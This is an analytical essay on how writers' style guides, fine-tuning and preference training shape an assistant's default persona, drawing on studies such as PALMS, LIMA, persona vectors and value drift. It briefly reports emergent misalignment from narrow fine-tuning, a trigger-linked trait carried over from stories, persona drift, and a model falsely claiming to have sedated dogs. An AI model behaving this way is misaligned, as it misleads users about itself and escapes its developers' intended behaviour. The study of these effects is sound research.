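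The available evidence about OpenAI's early workforce does not support Hern's explanation. None of the contractors who answered the InstructGPT survey gave their nationality as Nigerian. But fewer than half the team replied, and OpenAI may have used different workers for ChatGPT.

In a later study, Juzek and Ward looked at when a model acquires these words. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned version used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The preference for these words therefore appears mostly after the base model's training ends.

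Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse of certain words to training on human preferences, partly because nobody has shown that supervised fine-tuning causes it. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages, since the tuned model had been through both. The distinction matters here because Hern's claim includes examples that workers wrote. A developer could test which stage causes the overuse by counting these words after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences.

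Both studies also asked people to choose between versions of the same abstract. In the earlier one, 201 participants from India showed no significant preference for versions with the overused words, and tended to reject those that opened with "delve". Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. For the later study, they recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, excluded any version containing the best-known AI words, and matched the pairs for length. Participants chose the version with more of the words the tuned model favoured 52.4% of the time.

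The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their simplest test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the significance they report from it is based on a comparison with 0%, when guessing would give 50%. The model's results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing, a gap that could easily be chance.

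If the preference is real, reinforcement learning could magnify it a great deal. In the calculation used earlier for hedging, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred wording by

$$\left(\frac{0.524}{0.476}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about 2.6 with the penalty weight of 0.1 assumed there and about 120 with the weight of 0.02 that OpenAI used. The Llama models learned from preferences by a different method, so this indicates only how a bias too small for any ranker to notice could produce a conspicuous habit.

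The experiment did not test the claim about regional English, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward raise the possibility that people everywhere favour these words when they skim unfamiliar text and take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. They also note that the workers tend to be young and that almost all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. They leave it to future research to separate the effects of age, place, dialect and task.

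Chooi, in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, uses a natural experiment. A major annotation company closed its Nigerian operation between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Chooi compares how close each model family's word pairs are to Nigerian and to American English. Word pairs capture more of a dialect than a list of conspicuous words does. But Meta changed much else between the two releases, including the training text, and any of these changes could also have shifted the style.

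The dispute affects people who had no part in training. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Ugwuanyi describes how Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign students already had to prove they weren't cheating. A developer who bans words from demonstrations should have a better reason than that they sound foreign.

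Guides can be more specific about which English writers should use. LAION forbade grammatical errors without naming a standard, so a reviewer in Ohio might reject a phrase that is ordinary in Lagos. The assistant's manner can also change with the user's English. Ugwuanyi cites a 2024 study by Fleisig and others, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English and found 25% more demeaning content in responses to non-standard varieties than to standard American English. OpenAssistant's rule on politeness covers how users behave but not how they write. A guide could also ask writers to treat a user's dialect as normal, neither correcting nor imitating it unless asked, and the developer could test the rule by asking the model the same questions in several varieties.

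## Does the guidance set the default persona?

The rules on tone, opinions, refusals and length matter only if they affect how the finished assistant behaves. Writers may not follow them, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whatever the writers wrote. The base model also has tendencies of its own, and later training on rankings can change the assistant's manner.

### What the loss predicts

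The greeting example in the introduction showed that fine-tuning reproduces a mixture of habits when writers face one choice. The same holds for whole answers. Take one prompt, and let $w(a)$ be the share of writers who would give answer $a$ and $p(a)$ the model's probability of giving it. The average loss is

$$-\sum_a w(a)\log p(a) = -\sum_a w(a)\log w(a) + \sum_a w(a)\log\frac{w(a)}{p(a)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the writers, so training can't change it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $p(a) = w(a)$ for every answer. The model therefore reaches its lowest loss by giving each answer as often as the writers do.

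Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the demonstrations. Suppose 70% of demonstrations open by restating the question, and the model does so with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training can adjust. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $q - 0.7$, so each step raises $q$ when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above.

What users see also depends on how the assistant picks its words. If it samples from its own probabilities, about 70% of its answers will restate the question. Developers often sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes the share to

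$$\frac{0.7^{1/T}}{0.7^{1/T}+0.3^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.7, the assistant restates the question 77% of the time, and at 0.2, 99% of the time. If it always took the most likely word, it would restate the question every time, so a habit that most of the writers have can become one the assistant always has.

The formula treats restating as a single choice of word, but people restate questions in different ways. When asked "Can I freeze cooked rice?", the 70% who restate the question might start with "You", "Cooked", "Freezing", "It" or "Rice", with each word opening 14% of all answers, while the other 30% start with "Yes". "Yes" is then the most likely first word, and an assistant that always picks the most likely word would probably never restate the question. A guide meant to produce a particular opening should therefore specify its form, because a habit spread over many wordings can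 disappear.

Since the result covers whole answers, it also covers habits that go together. If half the writers greet the user and use bullet points, and the other half do neither, the model learns two distinct styles, and users will get one or the other depending on the first few words of the answer. If the guide tells all writers whether to greet the user and whether to use bullet points, the model learns a single style.

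The derivation assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, that users' prompts resemble the writers', and that nothing later changes the model. It also assumes many answers per prompt, but most datasets have one, so the model has to pick up a habit from similar prompts. With enough passes over the data, it can memorize each answer, and then its frequencies are no longer guaranteed to match the writers'.

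### Eighty answers written to a list of positions

The published experiment that comes closest to testing a guide predates InstructGPT. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) first wrote down the position a model should take on each of eight sensitive subjects. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective, and on politics it should be nonpartisan except where human rights or the law are at stake.

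Solaiman and Dennison then hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions. Seventy were on broad topics such as history and technology, and ten targeted subjects where the model had done badly. For those ten, the writer received an outline of the answer. A style guide called for "encyclopedic" answers, with no first person, anecdotes or contractions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the answers, and trained control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

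For the test, each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three people, who did not know which model had written an answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Subject | Base model | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
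| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Eighty answers is a very small training set, and 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in it, so the model did more than repeat what it had seen. The gains were uneven, though, and the largest was on human characteristics, a subject that at least two of the ten targeted demonstrations covered. Each rating rests on only 15 answers, so the small gain on terrorism could be chance.

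The style rules give a second check. Solaiman and Dennison print nine test answers from the base model and nine from the tuned one, chosen for having typical ratings. The word "I" appears in five of the base model's answers and in none of the tuned model's. If tuning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 70 times. Contractions appear in six base answers and five tuned ones, a difference too small to mean anything. One of the five training answers they publish also contains "don't", so the writer had not fully followed the rule against contractions either.

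In early trials with the largest model, the length and punctuation of its answers mostly matched the training answers after about 60 examples. One researcher wrote the first set of training answers herself. She judged them substandard, and the model's output was equally substandard. The professional's answers replaced hers.

It is harder to tell how much the written positions contributed. On a measure of toxicity, the control models scored between the base and tuned models, so good prose alone accounts for some of the improvement. But the control passages were not answers to questions, and a model trained on 80 calm, informative answers with no agreed positions might also have scored well. Solaiman and Dennison suggest comparing their models with ones trained on opposite values, which would settle this, but they did not run this comparison.

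### One thousand answers in one style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples and used no rankings. They took 750 from web forums and filtered them to suit the style of a helpful assistant, for instance by dropping any Stack Exchange answer that used "I" or "my". They wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, many of which open by acknowledging the question, and lightly edited the other 50 from an existing dataset.

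On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only teaches it a format for dealing with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

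The researchers did not measure how often the model copied their habits, although its published answer to a parent opens with "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" Only a minority of the training answers open with an acknowledgement like this. But a personal request for advice resembles the prompts that the researchers wrote and answered themselves, so the relevant frequency is how often the answers to similar prompts open this way.

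The same reasoning explains why a few added conversations improved the model so much. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The 30 conversations were 3% of the data but the only examples of how to handle a follow-up question. A rule can therefore take effect with few demonstrations if they are the only ones for that kind of prompt.

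*LIMA* provides weaker evidence that uniformity itself helps. In a separate test, a smaller model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filters selected for both quality and style, so the gain could come from either.

Some habits also remained after the filtering. When a user asked how to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog, the model replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." A developer probably wouldn't want an assistant to claim this, but a forum user might write it, and the base model was trained on many forum posts.

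### Which words fine-tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. The tuned model answered a prompt, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

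Across 1,000 prompts, Llama 2's base model ranked the chat version's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were style words, such as "Hello", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", and they clustered near the beginning of the answer. Tokens that carried facts mostly stayed in the top three.

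A small share of tokens can still determine the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, 5% to 7% is 10 to 14 tokens, and one of them may be the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". The method also gives the base model the tuned model's opening, so it measures how well the base model continues an assistant's answer that has already been started. Without that opening, the base model might have written a list of similar questions. The finding therefore fits the view that a guide mainly affects manner, and also shows how much depends on the first sentence.

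Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same manner from a base model without fine-tuning. They put a general instruction and three carefully styled examples, about 1,000 tokens in total, before each request and had OpenAI models grade the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, request only | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | not reported |
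| Base model, instruction and three styled examples | 4.33 | 4.74 |
| Meta's tuned chat model | 4.47 | 4.67 |

Plain examples helped little, while styled ones nearly closed the gap on the smaller model and slightly more than closed it on the larger. The added instruction accounts for some of the difference, but the style of three examples was apparently enough to bring out most of what graders liked about an assistant. Lin and colleagues' examples repeat the request in a friendly way, give a numbered list and end with a summary. A guide could ask for or forbid any of these habits.

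Two of the three tuned models had received only supervised fine-tuning, and the words that shifted in them were much the same as in the model trained with rankings. This suggests that demonstrations alone can produce these habits. But one of the two, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so its demonstrations may have included habits from OpenAI's rankings.

### What OpenAssistant's developers observed

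Kilcher and colleagues come closest to claiming outright that a guide set an assistant's behaviour. They report that the models followed the guidelines in validation experiments, but they give no figures and don't compare the models with the base model or with one tuned on other data.

The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the guide set the persona. A model tuned on almost any polite, helpful text would follow most of LAION's rules. The unusual rules are more informative, such as explaining to an insistent user that the assistant can only emulate other people's opinions. If OpenAssistant's models gave that explanation much more often than other assistants, the guide would be the likely cause.

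### Characters that the base model already knows

Some researchers think demonstrations only select one of the many characters a base model can already play. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Guessing who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, so training on web text rewards a model for learning such characters. On this view, post-training builds the assistant, including its values, from fragments of many speakers.

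Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such characters in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published versions saved throughout its training. They had each version write text that showed a trait, such as rudeness, and text that showed its opposite. A persona vector is the average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait.

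Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the base model's training, and vectors from early versions could still steer the finished assistant. The directions for rudeness or flattery therefore existed long before the model was trained on any demonstrations. This supports the idea that fine-tuning selects among traits the base model already has, though the experiment tested only four traits and its full results come from one model, with a similar pattern in a second.

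*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, traits of the characters carried over to the assistant, even though the stories included no examples of an assistant answering anybody. In one case, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger. Demonstrations are not the only text that can shape an assistant's persona, so a developer who attributes a habit to the guide may be wrong.

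Narrow training can have broad effects for the same reason. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. If a model infers from each demonstration what kind of speaker it is, one rule may shift behaviour it doesn't cover. For example, a guide that asks for bluntness might also make an assistant less patient, because blunt people in the training text are often impatient.

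A guide is still useful, because the choice of character matters a great deal. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used written constitutions and model-generated text to give three open models 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one. They report that this worked better than system prompts or steering the activations. Their experiments show that a written description can set a persona, but a model wrote the data, so they did not have to get people to follow a guide.

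Models can also drift away from their usual assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that this happens in some natural conversations, as well as when users deliberately push for it. The default that a guide sets is strongest at the start of a conversation and may weaken later.

### How much the rankings do

The other rival explanation is that ranking and reinforcement learning mostly set the default persona. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, and compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

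For a question with $N$ ordered options, the score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the smallest average number of steps by which the model's probability has to move along the scale to match the group's answers. Suppose a group unanimously picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0.

The base models were closest to groups with lower incomes and moderate politics. Several of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Here are the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, the model that Zhou and colleagues call DaVinci003:

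| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. It ended up closest to liberals because its match with them fell least. The two models may differ in ways other than tuning, so tuning may not account for all of the change.

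Much of the fall comes from the model's certainty. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas real groups are divided. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from writers who disagreed would have preserved some of that division. Reinforcement learning tends to remove it, because it amplifies slight preferences, as in the earlier example of hedging. Suppose a model gives one view 60% of the time, and judges prefer it to the opposite view in 52.5% of comparisons. With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, a model trained to the optimum would give that view about 99.6% of the time. OpenAI has not published enough about text-davinci-003 to confirm that this happened, but an effect of this size is consistent with the model's certainty.

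Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions the tuned models matched resemble the young, educated contractors in InstructGPT's survey, but say they can't conclude the contractors were the source because OpenAI's later data and workforce are not public. The resemblance is also loose, since OpenAI's survey results don't cover income or politics and most of the contractors who replied were not American. The instructions could have produced the same lean, for example by asking judges to mark down text that denigrates a protected group. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base model's opinions, so tuning with human feedback does not always move a model in this direction.

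Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances and training on preferences rarely changes them. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two datasets: WildChat, which consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, from which Zhao and colleagues took the longest answers. They saved versions of the models during training and asked each version 550 questions on 11 contested topics. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

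On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and supporting answers by 15. The same base model acquired different opinions from different demonstrations. A developer would expect a rule on opinions to have this effect.

Bhatia and colleagues' evidence on the later stage is more mixed than their summary suggests. They used three methods to train models further on a standard set of ranked answers, and describe the changes as minimal. But supporting answers on immigration rose by 2, 11 and 18 points depending on the method, and on climate change by 1, 20 and 27. Some of these changes are larger than the 15 points from Alpaca. The researchers say the effect was weak because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually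 take much the same stance. When they built a dataset in which the stances differed, training on preferences did reshape the model's values.

Rankings therefore change a trait if the rankers consistently favour it, which depends on their instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results also suggest that the training stages affect different traits. The vector for rudeness had less effect on the model after supervised fine-tuning, which they attribute to the polite demonstrations. The vectors for malice and flattery weakened only after training on preferences. These results measure how easily someone can push a model towards a trait rather than how often it shows the trait unprompted, so they are indirect evidence about the default persona.

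### Testing one rule at a time

A developer can test whether a particular rule worked without settling the general question. The developer writes prompts that the rule applies to but that don't mention it, then counts how often each version of the model follows the rule.

1. Choose a rule that a reader can check in the answer, such as LAION's rule to present at least two views when a user asks for an opinion.
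2. Write about 200 prompts, such as "Should schools make pupils wear a uniform?", and keep them out of the training data.
3. Collect answers from the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model, using the temperature that users will get. The base model needs a cue that an answer comes next. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:".
4. Have a person or another model mark whether each answer follows the rule, without knowing which version wrote it. If a model does the marking, check a sample by hand. Two of Bhatia and colleagues' researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.
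5. Count how often the writers' own demonstrations follow the rule on prompts where it applies.

The last count separates a rule that writers ignored from one that the model failed to learn. These results are invented:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give two views on questions of value | 92% | 14% | 83% | 85% |
| Open with the answer | 88% | 35% | 79% | 41% |
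| Reply in the user's language | 99% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Name the specific doubt | 46% | 9% | 41% | 38% |
| Ask what an unclear request means | 90% | 4% | 22% | 20% |

The rule on two views worked, and later training didn't change its effect. The rule to open with the answer also worked at first, but training on rankings nearly reversed its effect, so the developer should check what instructions the rankers received. The base model already replied in the user's language, so little of that behavior can be credited to the guide.

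Fewer than half of the writers' answers say what specifically is uncertain, and the model copied this pattern. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, but a clearer rule with two or three examples might. When requests were unclear, the writers followed the guide, but the model did not learn to do the same. The dataset probably had few vague prompts, and if so, the developer should commission more demonstrations that use them.

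A rise from 14% to 83% still overstates the effect of the rule about presenting two views, since fine-tuning on any sensible answers would probably have raised the figure. The developer can measure that increase by training a second copy of the base model on the same prompts, with answers by people who never saw the rule. If that copy presents two views 31% of the time, the rule accounts for 52 of the 69 points. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 52-point effect would be clear.

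Collecting several answers to each prompt adds less information than it seems to, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. With $m$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same prompt, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Five answers to each of 200 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 333. Writing more prompts is usually the better use of effort.

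The developer should also ask questions the rule does not cover. An assistant that presents two views on school uniforms and also on whether the moon landings happened has learned the rule too broadly. Repeating some prompts late in long conversations would show whether the habit lasts, given the drift Lu and colleagues found.

Persona vectors are another way to check broad traits such as politeness. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using them to monitor how a model's character changes. They suit traits that a developer can describe in a sentence, and are less useful for a rule such as opening with the answer, which people of any character might follow.

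Writing two sets of demonstrations is the main cost of the test, but a trial can be small. Solaiman and Dennison's largest model had mostly picked up the length and punctuation of its training answers after about 60 examples. Other rules may need more examples, since this result covers only one model and two simple habits. A pilot of a few hundred answers would still let a developer drop or rewrite a rule before paying for thousands.
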